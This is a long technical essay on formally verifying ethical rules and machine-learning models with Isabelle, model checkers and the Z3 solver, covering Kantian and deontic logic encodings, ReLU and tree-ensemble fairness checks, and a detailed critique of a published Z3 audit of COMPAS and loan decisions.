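Kant's Formula of Universal Law permits people to act only on principles, which he called maxims, that they could will everyone to follow. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) adds a formal version of this rule to an existing deontic logic in the interactive theorem prover Isabelle. Singh gives a maxim three parts: circumstances, an act and a goal, as in "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money". An agent wills a maxim by performing the act whenever the circumstances hold. The maxim is effective if the agent achieves the goal exactly when willing it, and it is not universalizable if it stops being effective once everyone wills it. The false-promise maxim fails this test because lenders would stop lending if everyone willed it. Singh's axiom prohibits every "well-formed" maxim that is not universalizable.

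Singh first used Isabelle's model finder, Nitpick, to show that the axiom did not already follow from the underlying logic. With the axiom added, Nitpick found a model, so the enlarged system is consistent. Singh then compared three systems on eight tests:

- The universal law is stronger than the underlying logic.
- What is obligatory for one person is obligatory for everyone.
- Obligations never contradict each other.
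- An obligation to do A and B is the same as an obligation to do A and an obligation to do B.
- Acts that not everyone could perform are prohibited.
- The system judges maxims, not bare acts.
- The system can prohibit acts that depend on a convention, such as false promises.
- The system can prohibit acts that depend on no convention, such as violence.

The underlying logic alone passes none of the eight tests. A version that Moshe Kroy proposed in 1976 passes the first two, and Singh's passes all eight. Passing all eight is weaker evidence than it seems, because Singh used the tests to guide development and proves that the third follows from the fourth.

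Singh's most interesting result, which was not on the list, is that the axiom becomes inconsistent if it covers badly formed maxims. These are maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". The inconsistency probably arises because anyone in those circumstances performs the act automatically. A prohibition would then forbid something unavoidable, which conflicts with the underlying logic's principle that "ought" implies "can". Singh had not seen the restriction to well-formed maxims discussed in the literature on Kant, and argues that badly formed ones can't guide action anyway.

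The restriction creates its own problem, though. Singh's formula for "the circumstances do not contain the act" negates "if the circumstances hold, the agent performs the act". In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The axiom applies only to maxims that are well formed in every possible world, so it covers only maxims whose circumstances always hold and whose act the agent never performs. That agent does not will the maxim, so "everyone wills it" is false. "If everyone wills it, it is not effective" is then true simply because its first part is false, and the axiom prohibits the maxim even if it is innocent.

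None of the eight tests could detect this, because none requires that anything remain permitted. Singh separately proves that joking is permissible, but the proof assumes that the maxim about joking is well formed. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", this assumption and the axiom together contradict the conclusion, so the proof rests on inconsistent assumptions and does not show that joking is permissible. The reported consistency check covered the axioms but not this proof's assumptions.

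### Testing legal rules with LogiKEy

Singh built on LogiKEy, a method for developing and testing ethical and legal rules. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) sets out the method, which has three layers: a deontic logic, a set of rules written in that logic, and concrete cases. All three are definitions in higher-order logic, so the same provers and model finders work on each layer. If a test fails, the user may change the rules or the deontic logic.

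Their example uses European data protection law, the GDPR. Personal data must be processed lawfully, and data that a company has processed unlawfully must be erased. A separate agreement with the customer adds that the company must keep lawfully processed data. Finally, the company has processed some data unlawfully. These four statements seem compatible, but Nitpick finds no model of them in standard deontic logic, and a prover derives a contradiction within milliseconds:

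1. Lawful processing is obligatory.
2. It is obligatory that lawfully processed data are not erased.
3. From 1 and 2, not erasing the data is obligatory.
4. The data were processed unlawfully, so erasing them is obligatory.
5. Steps 3 and 4 conflict, because standard deontic logic does not allow contradictory obligations.

Since anything follows from a contradiction, the prover also derives an obligation to kill a person called Mary. This absurd sentence is a test case that the rule set should not prove.

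The contradiction here comes from the logic. Standard deontic logic evaluates obligations only in ideal worlds, where nobody processes data unlawfully, so it handles duties that arise from a violation badly. A dyadic deontic logic instead has conditional obligations, written O(B | A), which are true when B holds in the best of the worlds where A holds. This removes the contradiction because the duty to erase then concerns the best worlds with unlawful processing, while the duty to keep data concerns the best worlds overall.

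The GDPR case has the form of Chisholm's paradox, a standard test for deontic logics. In the paradox, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. Each conditional has two natural translations into standard deontic logic, and Benzmüller and colleagues check all four combinations. One is inconsistent, and in each of the others at least one sentence is redundant because it follows from another. For example, translating "if he goes, he ought to tell them" as g → Ot makes it follow from the fact that he does not go.

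### Checking a robot's choices

Such tests can also cover a program that applies ethical rules. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studies a component that simulates each action open to a robot and selects those with the least bad outcomes. The component gives humans priority over the robot and treats a fall into a hole as worse than a collision. The paper uses a model checker, which explores every possible run of a program instead of deriving a theorem from axioms.

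The researchers placed a robot and two simulated humans on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot could divert a human by getting in the way. The model checker verified that the robot always reached its goal, but it could not verify that both humans always stayed out of the hole. A weaker property held for each human: the human never fell in if the robot believed that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

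However, a second tool calculated that the second human falls into the hole with probability 0.71875. The robot first moved to a far corner, and when both humans moved at once, the hole lay between the robot and the second human. There was no safe path, so the property did not apply, and the failed property was more informative.

Dennis and colleagues also tested the selection component without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions and varied which of four bad outcomes each action would cause, covering all 65,536 cases. Whenever the component chose an action that would leave a human in the hole, every other action would have done the same. This shows that the component follows its priorities, but the priorities and the predicted outcomes come from outside it.

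A newer system, described in Drechsler and Plump's *Formal Raising* (2026), has the same limit. It compares two actions on the highest-ranked ethical property where they differ and prefers the one that does better. In one example, giving an attacker false information about someone's location ranks above telling the truth, because protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness 50. If two actions violate the same number of properties at every priority level, the program reports a tie instead of picking one arbitrarily. Drechsler and Plump suggest using such ties to find where the rules need more detail.

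### Specifications written by language models

Language models now write many formal specifications, so researchers have begun to test specifications automatically. These tests are needed because a verifier can accept an inadequate specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a machine-written specification for a small Java function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The verifier OpenJML accepts the specification, although it covers too few inputs and allows wrong outputs for some of the inputs it covers. OpenJML also accepts the specification "ensures true", which every program meets.

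The remedy is again to list what the specification should accept and what it should reject. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), a language model writes test cases along with the specification. A testing tool checks that the specification accepts each intended output, then tries random and slightly altered outputs to see whether the specification accepts any wrong ones. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) obtains wrong outputs by damaging a correct program, for instance by changing an "and" to an "or". The specification should reject any answer that differs from the correct program's. *SpecRL* (2026) trains the model that writes the specification by rewarding it according to the share of wrong outputs the specification rejects.

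These tests only sample the possible outputs, and they can be wrong. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) points out that if a task has several right answers, altering one may produce another. A good specification then scores lower for accepting it. The verifier's weaknesses can also distort a score. *Spec-Harness* examines an existing measure of completeness, under which "ensures true" scores 0.09 instead of zero only because OpenJML could not complete a proof about one of the damaged programs and the measure counted this as a detected error.

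### When the author of the rules also writes the tests

The person who wrote the rules usually chooses the tests too. The same misunderstanding can then shape both, and a perfect score shows only that the author is consistent. Singh's eight tests illustrate this danger. Lokhorst's result also depends on the choice of tests. Lokhorst mentions a fifth reasonable requirement, that purely factual statements should never imply obligations, and notes that only R, of the seven logics, meets it. But R fails test D, so every candidate would fail if this requirement were added.

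The objection limits what passing a test can show, but failing one is informative no matter who wrote it. A failure proves that the rules conflict with something their author believed about them, and authors often don't know what their own rules imply. Singh, for example, did not expect badly formed maxims to cause a contradiction. Benzmüller and colleagues recount a more famous case, in which an automated prover found an inconsistency that scholars had missed in the axioms of Kurt Gödel's original argument for the existence of God.

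Tests from other people reduce the problem further. Lokhorst took the four formulas from Mally and later commentators. In *LogiKEy workbench*, Benzmüller, Farjami and colleagues (2020) published Isabelle files that anyone can reuse, containing deontic logics, paradoxes and sets of rules. Chisholm's paradox long predates the GDPR, so nobody could have designed it to suit a particular encoding of that law. For a loan policy, rejected applicants and their advisers would be good sources of tests because they have reason to look for cases the lender overlooked.

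## How Z3 answers questions about networks and decision trees

Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft Research, has arithmetic built in, whereas a first-order prover has to derive even 2 + 1 = 3 from axioms. This makes Z3 far better suited to trained networks and decision trees. Its SAT engine handles "and", "or" and "not", while its theory solvers handle numbers and functions.

### The loop between logic and arithmetic

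A SAT engine looks for truth values that make a logical formula true. It treats a comparison such as x > 0 as a statement that is either true or false, and ignores what the comparison means. A theory solver then checks whether any numbers give the comparisons the chosen truth values.

Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, in *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, illustrate this with the formula "(x > 0 or y > 0) and x + y < 0". One possible run goes as follows:

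1. The SAT engine makes x + y < 0 true, because the formula requires it, and guesses that x > 0 and y > 0 are both true.
2. The theory solver reports a contradiction, because two positive numbers cannot have a negative sum.
3. Z3 adds the clause "not x > 0, or not y > 0" and withdraws its last guess.
4. Since x > 0 is still true, the new clause makes y > 0 false.
5. The theory solver finds numbers that fit, such as x = 1 and y = −2, and Z3 answers "sat".

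The clause added in step 3 is called a conflict clause. It rules out every assignment that contains the same contradiction, however many other comparisons the formula has. If the conflict clauses eventually leave no assignments to try, Z3 returns "unsat". Z3 can also consult the theory solver earlier. Once x > 0 is true, arithmetic alone shows that y > 0 must be false, so Z3 never guesses that y > 0 is true.

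For linear arithmetic, the theory solver uses the simplex method. It names each weighted sum, so that every comparison becomes an upper or lower limit on a single variable. Suppose that s = x + y and that the SAT engine has chosen x ≥ 0, s ≤ 2 and s ≥ 2. The method starts with every variable at 0, which puts s below its lower limit. It sets s to 2, rewrites the equation as y = s − x and gets y = 2. All the limits now hold, so this is a solution. If a variable is outside its limits and no other variable in its equation can change in the direction needed to correct it, there is no solution, and the solver builds the conflict clause from the conflicting limits. Z3 calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding errors.

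### What the three answers mean

Besides "sat" and "unsat", Z3 can answer "unknown", which means it could not determine whether the formulas can all be true together, according to *Basic Commands*, a guide to the solver. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the real model on its values. An "unsat" answer has no equally simple check, so a later section covers certificates.

"Unknown" can mean that Z3 ran out of time or that its methods cannot handle the formulas. In a Z3 tutorial, Zucker notes that the solver immediately fails on equations such as 2ˣ = 3 and also fails to factor the product of two ten-digit numbers. ReLU networks and decision trees need only linear arithmetic, so for them "unknown" normally means that Z3 ran out of time or memory.

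### Functions without a fixed meaning

Z3 can also reason about a function that has no definition. Microsoft's *Uninterpreted Functions and Constants* defines an uninterpreted function as one with no meaning attached in advance, so it can take any interpretation consistent with the constraints. The solver assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs, and it applies this rule using a procedure called congruence closure.

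Suppose a lender computes a credit score with a secret function f of income and debts, and approves applicants who score at least 600. To prove that two applicants with the same income and debts always receive the same decision, the user asserts the opposite:

- i₁ = i₂ and d₁ = d₂
- f(i₁, d₁) ≥ 600
- f(i₂, d₂) < 600

Congruence closure derives f(i₁, d₁) = f(i₂, d₂), and the arithmetic solver then finds a contradiction. Z3 returns "unsat" whatever function f is, so the proof still holds however the scoring model is retrained. If f also takes gender as an input, two applicants of different gender can receive different scores, and the answer becomes "sat". The "sat" result shows only that some function would discriminate. The encoding must include the weights of the lender's function to show whether that function does.

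### A network with two ReLUs

Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

To prove that y never exceeds 1.2, the user asserts that it does. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, each operator comes before the things it applies to, and `ite` stands for "if, then, else":

```
(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const x2 Real)
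(declare-const y Real)
(define-fun relu ((z Real)) Real (ite (>= z 0.0) z 0.0))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x1) (<= x1 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x2) (<= x2 1.0)))
(assert (= y (+ (relu (- x1 x2)) (relu (- (+ x1 x2) 1.0)))))
(assert (> y 1.2))
(check-sat)
```

Each ReLU is either on, when it returns its input, or off, when it returns 0. This gives four cases, and in each of them y is a simple expression:

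| First ReLU | Second ReLU | y | Why y is at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ − 1 | x₁ ≤ 1 |
| on | off | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0 |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 is less than 1 |

No case allows y > 1.2, so Z3 returns "unsat" and the property holds. The true maximum is 1, which the network reaches whenever x₁ = 1. Each ReLU can reach 1 separately, so adding their maxima would only show that y ≤ 2. The case analysis gives a tighter bound because it accounts for both units depending on the same inputs.

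Z3's loop could reach this result in four rounds:

1. The SAT engine tries both units on. Simplex finds a contradiction, and the conflict clause says that at least one unit is off.
2. With the first unit still on, the second must be off. This also fails. The two conflict clauses together imply that the first unit is off.
3. The SAT engine tries the second unit on, which fails too, so the second unit must be off.
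4. With both units off, y is 0, which contradicts y > 1.2. There are no guesses left to withdraw, so Z3 answers "unsat".

To test the claim that y ≤ 0.5, the user changes the last assertion to y > 0.5. The answer is now "sat". One counterexample is the input (1, 0), where the first ReLU returns 1, the second returns 0 and y is 1.

A short program can write such an encoding for a trained network. In a blog post, Zucker trains a network with one input and hidden layers of 20 and 25 ReLUs to imitate a polynomial. About twenty lines of Python copy the weights into Z3 and have it check whether the error ever reaches 0.5. Z3 handles this easily. The 45 ReLUs have about 35 trillion on/off combinations, but very few can occur with a single input. Zucker doubts that the same encoding would work for networks of realistic size.

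### Decision trees and ensembles

A decision tree translates directly into nested if-then-else expressions with a constant at the end of each path. An ensemble typically adds up the constants from many trees. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, encodes an ensemble that predicts where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways towards a free edge, such as a river bank. A simplified version has two trees, where g is the depth of the groundwater in metres, p the strength of the shaking and d the distance to the edge in kilometres:

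- Tree 1, if g < 2.5: 0.3 if p < 0.42, otherwise 0.5.
- Tree 1, if g ≥ 2.5: −0.1 if p < 0.42, otherwise 0.05.
- Tree 2: 0.2 if d < 1, otherwise −0.3.

The model predicts sliding when the sum is positive. Sliding is very unlikely above deep groundwater, so the specification requires that the model never predict it when g > 5. The negated specification is that g > 5 and the sum is positive. Since g > 5 rules out the first line, the largest possible sum is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. The model therefore violates the specification, and g = 5.5, d = 0.5, p = 0.45 is a counterexample.

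Trees are easier to encode exactly than networks because each test compares one input with a fixed number. The inputs that follow a given path form a box, and the tree's output is constant inside it. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) gives an example with three trees that have three, four and two paths, so there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 ways to choose one path from each tree. A combination can occur only if its three boxes overlap, and the ensemble's output is constant within the overlap. A ReLU network also divides its inputs into finitely many regions, but its output usually varies within each region.

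The encoding must match the software in detail. Kumar's training software adds a constant to every sum and stores it separately from the trees, so an encoding that leaves it out describes a different model. The software also uses 32-bit numbers, and Kumar converts the thresholds to match.

The full model has 100 trees with a total of 2,380 leaves and was trained on data from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. It classifies 82.5% of the test sites correctly, yet Z3 found counterexamples to all four of its specifications, each within a second. Under one specification, the model should not predict sliding at a site with weak shaking that is far from any edge. Only four of the 7,291 recorded sites meet those conditions, so an accuracy test would almost certainly have missed the error.

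Another specification requires that stronger shaking never lower the predicted risk. It compares two inputs, so the encoding needs two copies of the model. Kumar retrained the model under a constraint that enforces this property, and Z3 then took 480 seconds to prove it. Checking each tree separately took 0.6 seconds and also proves the property, because a sum of nondecreasing functions is nondecreasing. This shortcut is sound but not complete, since a decrease in one tree might be offset by an increase in another. The retrained model still violated the other three specifications, and its accuracy fell to 69.3%.

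Solvers have handled larger ensembles too. *VeriGB*, the tool in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019), used a standard SMT solver to check robustness for models with hundreds of trees. Kumar cites a method by Varshney and colleagues that combines SMT with integer programming and handles 800 trees. The number of inputs also matters, and Kumar's model has only four. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that checking the robustness of a single tree takes time proportional to its size, while the same problem for ensembles is NP-complete.

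Some researchers replace a network with a decision tree to make verification easier. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) describes how Bastani and colleagues trained a network to play the video game Pong and extracted a tree from it. An SMT solver verified properties of the tree within seconds. The proof covers only the tree, so the tree has to play the game in place of the network.

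### Two applicants who differ in one attribute

Z3 again needs two copies of the model to check whether two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, can receive different decisions.

Suppose the two-ReLU network above decides on loans. Let x₁ be income on a scale from 0 to 1 and x₂ a protected attribute with the value 0 or 1, and let the lender approve when y > 0.5. With a prime marking the second applicant, the query is:

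- x₁ = x₁′
- x₂ and x₂′ are each 0 or 1, and x₂ ≠ x₂′
- y and y′ are the network's outputs for the two applicants
- y > 0.5 and y′ ≤ 0.5

The answer is "unsat". When x₂ = 0, the first ReLU returns x₁ and the second returns 0. When x₂ = 1, the first returns 0 and the second returns x₁. The sum is x₁ in both cases, so the protected attribute does not affect the output, even though the network uses it.

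The result depends on encoding the attribute correctly. If the user lets x₂ take any value between 0 and 1, the answer changes to "sat". An applicant with income 0.6 gets an output of 0.6 when x₂ = 0 but only 0.2 when x₂ = 0.5. This counterexample is worthless because no applicant has x₂ = 0.5.

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) uses Z3 to answer the same question about networks trained on bank, credit and census data. Many such networks end in a sigmoid, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A sigmoid contains an exponential, which is outside linear arithmetic. *Fairify* avoids encoding the sigmoid by comparing only the signs of the two scores, which is enough because the sigmoid's output exceeds ½ exactly when the score is positive.

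A stricter version of the question also lets the applicants differ slightly in other attributes, for example by five years in age. Zhao and colleagues point out that this makes counterexamples inevitable if the decision depends on a continuous attribute, because two applicants can fall just either side of the cut-off. They therefore consider only cases where the model's confidence in its decision for one of the two applicants exceeds a chosen threshold.

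One counterexample shows that unequal treatment is possible, but not how common it is. For ensembles of 50 trees of depth three, Zhao and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits on the share of possible inputs that belong to a counterexample pair. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts, within a guaranteed margin of error, the regions of the input space where changing chosen attributes can flip the answer. Neither figure is the share of real applicants affected, because applicants are not spread evenly over all possible inputs.

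### Why a general solver slows down

Two ReLUs gave four cases, and each further ReLU can double the number, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases. Each case is easy by itself. *Arithmetic Reasoning in Z3*, a lecture on the solver, notes that linear constraints joined by "and" take only polynomial time to solve, whereas adding "or" makes the problem NP-hard. Albarghouthi explains that the SAT engine may end up trying every combination of on and off, calling simplex for each. Conflict clauses save a lot of work when a contradiction involves only a few ReLUs, because one clause then excludes many combinations. In the proof above, each contradiction involved every ReLU in the network, so each clause excluded only one combination.

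A cleverer solver can avoid many of these cases but probably not the worst-case explosion. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network can meet given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because one can quickly check a proposed solution by running the network. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, they translate 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values satisfies a list of clauses, each with three statements joined by "or".

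The translation uses 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, and the clause "a or b or c" becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)).

This expression is 0 when a, b and c are all 0. When at least one of them is 1, the maximum is 0 and the expression is 1. The network adds the results for all m clauses, so the sum can reach m only if some choice of truth values satisfies every clause. A fast method for verifying networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which no one knows how to do.

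A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the translation has to exclude. The extra expression that Katz and colleagues give for this does not work as printed, because it also accepts ½. The translation can instead require x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal 0 for every input x. For inputs from 0 to 1, this holds only at x = 0 and x = 1.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify, but early attempts with general-purpose solvers handled only tiny networks. Urban and Miné recount that Pulina and Tacchella published the first formal verification method for neural networks in 2010 and tested it on a network with three hidden neurons. Their 2012 follow-up study reached 20. The encoding approximated the networks' sigmoids with straight segments, and making the approximation ten times more precise made the encoding a hundred times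 larger.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues tried Z3 on two of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Z3 solved none of eight simple queries within four hours, and two other SMT solvers, Yices and MathSat, solved two each. Every query had a solution, so the solvers only had to find one input for each, not rule out every case. Katz and colleagues blame the lack of direct support for ReLUs and the amount of computation exact arithmetic takes. Their own solver, Reluplex, which puts off splitting ReLUs into cases, solved each query in at most 93 seconds.

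Z3 can settle more networks if another program simplifies them first. Biswas and Rajan tested Z3 on the two-applicant question for 25 networks with between 10 and 318 neurons. On its own, Z3 settled one network within a limit of 30 hours. Their tool, Fairify, divides the possible inputs into boxes and calculates the range of values each neuron can take within a box. It then removes the neurons that are always off there and gives Z3 the smaller network. Dividing the inputs without removing neurons did not help, but with both steps, Z3 settled 19 of the 25 within 30 minutes each. If Z3 still runs out of time on a box, Fairify also removes neurons that were almost always off in simulations, and a proof then applies only to the reduced network.

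All 19 results were counterexamples. One unfair pair in any box shows that the whole network is unfair, but proving the network fair requires "unsat" for every box. For the smallest network, with 10 neurons, Fairify completed less than 1% of 16,000 boxes in the half hour. For a credit network with 24 neurons, it completed all 201 boxes, proving the network fair in 199 and finding unfair pairs in the other two.

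## A Z3 audit of recorded loan and recidivism decisions

Biswas and Rajan need access to a network's weights, which companies often keep secret, but past decisions are easier to obtain. In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya and Rao (2025) use Z3 to check two sets of recorded decisions against ethical rules. They write the rules in deontic logic, with extra operators for "always" and "eventually". One set comes from a loan prediction system and the other from COMPAS, a commercial tool by Northpointe that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Priya and Rao conclude that both systems break fairness rules and are therefore unethical. Drechsler and Plump call the work particularly relevant to their plans for ethical rules about behaviour over time.

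In their March 2026 revision, Priya and Rao state that they reason about recorded outcomes, not about a model's architecture or learned weights. Their verdicts therefore apply at most to the people in the table. They promise to release their code, but no public copy had appeared by early December 2026, so the only guide to how they reached their verdicts is the printed algorithms, which may differ from the programs they ran.

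### From rules to columns

The rules use predicates, which are true or false of each person (or, for S, of each pair of people). Priya and Rao define every predicate in words and then equate it with a condition on the data:

| System | Predicate | Meaning in words | Condition in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | ρ | The person has prior offences | `priors_count` > 0 |
| COMPAS | σ | The system labels the person a recidivist | `decile_score` ≥ 5 |
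| COMPAS | λ | The system performs a recidivism assessment | `is_recid` = 1 |
| COMPAS | η | The system considers sensitive attributes | `race` = African-American |
| COMPAS | β | The system permits an appeal | `score_text` = High |
| Loans | α, γ | Credit score (α) or income (γ) is high enough | Value reaches a threshold |
| Loans | θ | The person applies for a loan | True for everyone in the table |
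| Loans | δ | The system approves the application | `approved` = 1 |
| Loans | S | Two applicants have similar finances | Scores and incomes each within a set margin |
| Loans | η | The system considers sensitive attributes | `gender` = Female |
| Loans | β | The system permits an appeal | Application rejected |

Several conditions don't match the words they encode. The column `is_recid` records whether a defendant reoffended, not whether COMPAS assessed them. "Considers race" has become "is African-American", which describes the defendant, not the system. The condition for appeals is also odd, because a defendant with a score of 6 counts as labelled a recidivist but has no right to appeal. COMPAS calls scores of 5 to 7 "Medium" and only 8 to 10 "High", according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the news organisation's analysis of records from Broward County,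 Florida.

Each system has five properties, which apply to every person in the table. In the formulas, O means "obligatory", P "permitted", □ "always" and ◇ "eventually".

| COMPAS property | Formula | Reported verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Assessing people with prior offences is always permissible | □P(ρ → λ) | Satisfied |
| (b) The system must assess people without using sensitive attributes | O(¬η → λ) | Not satisfied |
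| (c) It must not label people recidivists based on sensitive attributes | ¬P(η → σ) | Not satisfied |
| (d) It must not label people recidivists if they have no prior offences | ¬P(¬ρ → σ) | Not satisfied |
| (e) Anyone labelled a recidivist may eventually appeal | □(σ → ◇Pβ) | Satisfied |

| Loan property | Formula | Reported verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The system must decide on every application | □(θ → O(δ ∨ ¬δ)) | Satisfied |
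| (b) It approves anyone with a sufficient credit score or income | □((α ∨ γ) → δ) | Satisfied |
| (c) Similar applicants must receive the same decision | O(S → same decision) | Not satisfied |
| (d) It must not base decisions on sensitive attributes | ¬P(η → δ) | Not satisfied |
| (e) Rejected applicants may appeal | P(¬δ → β) | Satisfied |

Loan property (a) is vacuous because "approved or not approved" is true of every application, including one that never received a decision. To test whether applicants receive a decision, the encoding needs a separate predicate for rejection, so that an application can be neither approved nor rejected. Property (e) also holds by construction, because the encoding treats every rejected applicant as having the right to appeal, so a lender with no appeals procedure would satisfy it.

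Of the ten properties, only (b) does not use "obligatory" or "permitted". It makes a real claim about the records, that the lender refused nobody whose credit score or income reached its threshold. Even this claim would be vacuously true if the thresholds were so high that nobody reached them.

The operators for time add little. The COMPAS algorithm gives each person the same data at every moment. It also declares a "later than or equal to" relation without any axioms, so Z3 can put the moments in any order, or even in a circle.

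### Can "unsat" depend on discrimination?

The COMPAS algorithm enters the data, then adds the five properties one at a time and runs a check after each. It declares `Perm` ("permitted") and `Obl` ("obligatory") as uninterpreted functions that each take a truth value and a moment in time and return a truth value. It gives no axioms for either function.

This repeats the mistake in the exercise about what Carla knows. Because equal inputs give equal outputs, either every true statement is permitted at a given moment or none is, and the same goes for false statements.

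The verdicts then depend on whether the earlier properties are still in the solver. As *Basic Commands* explains, each check covers all the formulas asserted so far, unless the user removes some with `pop` or erases everything with `reset`. The printed algorithm contains neither command.

Suppose first that the program clears each property before adding the next, keeping only the data. Z3 can satisfy (a) and (e) by making everything permitted, (b) by making everything obligatory, and (c) and (d) by making nothing permitted. All five checks therefore return "sat" on any data, including the records of an openly racist system.

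If the program follows the algorithm as printed, the properties accumulate. Properties (a) and (b) are still satisfiable together, because one uses only `Perm` and the other only `Obl`. Property (c) then causes a contradiction, which a single white defendant who reoffended is enough to produce:

1. Since λ is true for this defendant, ρ → λ is true. Property (a) therefore makes true statements permitted.
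2. Since η is false for this defendant, η → σ is true. Property (c) therefore makes true statements not permitted.

ProPublica counts 966 white defendants who reoffended within two years, and each of them produces this contradiction. The contradiction does not depend on their COMPAS scores, so Z3 would return "unsat" even if COMPAS had given every defendant the same score. The checks for (d) and (e) also return "unsat", because adding formulas never removes a contradiction.

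Adding the missing laws of deontic logic would not rescue the encoding. In standard deontic logic, every tautology is obligatory, no statement is obligatory together with its negation, and a statement is permitted when its negation is not obligatory. If `Obl` depends only on a truth value, the first law makes true statements obligatory and the second makes false ones not obligatory. "Obligatory" then means the same as "true", as in Mally's system, and so does "permitted". The five properties become ordinary claims about the defendants:

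- (a) Everyone with prior offences reoffended.
- (b) Everyone who is not African-American reoffended.
- (c) Everyone is African-American and scored below 5.
- (d) Nobody has prior offences, and everyone scored below 5.
- (e) Everyone who scored 5 or more is in the "High" band.

All five are false of the Broward County records. None of the three ways of running the checks gives the published verdicts:

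| COMPAS property | Reported | Cleared after each check | As printed | With deontic laws added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Satisfied | sat | sat | unsat |
| (b) | Not satisfied | sat | sat | unsat |
| (c) | Not satisfied | sat | unsat | unsat |
| (d) | Not satisfied | sat | unsat | unsat |
| (e) | Satisfied | sat | unsat | unsat |

The loan verdicts have a similar problem. If `Perm` and `Obl` work as they do in the COMPAS algorithm, Z3 can satisfy (a), (c) and (d) together by making everything obligatory and nothing permitted. The two reported failures therefore cannot come from these formulas, with or without a reset. In an earlier version of the paper, the loan algorithm leaves out the deontic operators, and its formulas for (c) and (d) both end in a statement of the form "A or not A". These formulas are tautologies, so a solver should never find them unsatisfiable, but the algorithm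 lists "unsat" for both.

Obligation can be encoded soundly, as in the deontic logics that Benzmüller and colleagues automate. In these logics, whether a statement is obligatory depends on ideal worlds and not just the actual one, so two statements that are both actually true can differ in whether they are obligatory.

### "Does not use race" as a formula

Even with a proper deontic logic, property (c) would not test whether COMPAS uses race. Priya and Rao define "permitted" in the usual way, so saying that η → σ is not permitted means that its negation, "η and not σ", is obligatory. With the data conditions filled in, property (c) requires every defendant to be African-American and score below 5.

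Replacing "if" with "and" repairs property (d) but not property (c). Property (d) becomes ¬P(¬ρ ∧ σ), which forbids labelling someone with no prior offences a recidivist. Property (c) becomes ¬P(η ∧ σ), which forbids giving any African-American defendant a score of 5 or more. A tool that ignored race would break this rule if it gave even one African-American defendant with a long criminal record a score of 5, yet a tool that labelled every white defendant and no African-American defendant a recidivist would satisfy it.

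A formula about one defendant's row cannot express the rule, because a model uses race if changing only the defendant's race would change the score. Checking that means comparing two inputs, as in the two-applicant query, and the model has to be available to run on both. COMPAS calculates scores from 137 questions, and ProPublica reported that race is not one of them, so COMPAS does not use race in the literal sense. Answers to other questions, such as whether a parent was ever in jail, may still be correlated with race, but "uses race" and "uses something correlated with race" need different specifications.

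Loan property (c) does compare two people, but it does not include gender. Two women with almost identical finances can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off and receive different decisions, which violates the property. In the earlier version, Priya and Rao still describe its failure as clear discrimination by gender.

### The axioms and their uses

Much of the paper consists of axioms and theorems about ethical AI systems in general. The COMPAS algorithm uses none of the axioms, so they do not support its verdicts. The axioms would also benefit from tests of whether they imply sentences that they should not.

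One axiom is meant to state that every action of an ethical system follows ethical guidelines, but the printed formula omits the condition that the system is ethical. The next axiom states that any action that follows the guidelines is ethically required. Together they imply that everything any AI system does is ethically required. Two other axioms state that a system is ethical if it relies on an external tool to explain its decisions, and that ethical systems are always fair. These imply that any biased lending model is always fair if it relies on such a tool.

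The framework still has some value. Its table linking predicates to columns lets outsiders check each link, which would be much harder if the links existed only in code. The axioms also separate fairness in training from fairness after deployment, and allow for systems that are fair at one time and unfair at another.

Z3 can also check deontic rules for conflicts without any decision records. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) does this for research that uses people's financial data to study their mental health. The researchers collect ethical requirements from an ethics review, a data protection assessment and the EU's AI Act, write them in deontic temporal logic and use Z3 to look for conflicts. Satisfiability is the right test here because "sat" means that a project can meet all the encoded requirements at once.

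### Better questions for the same records

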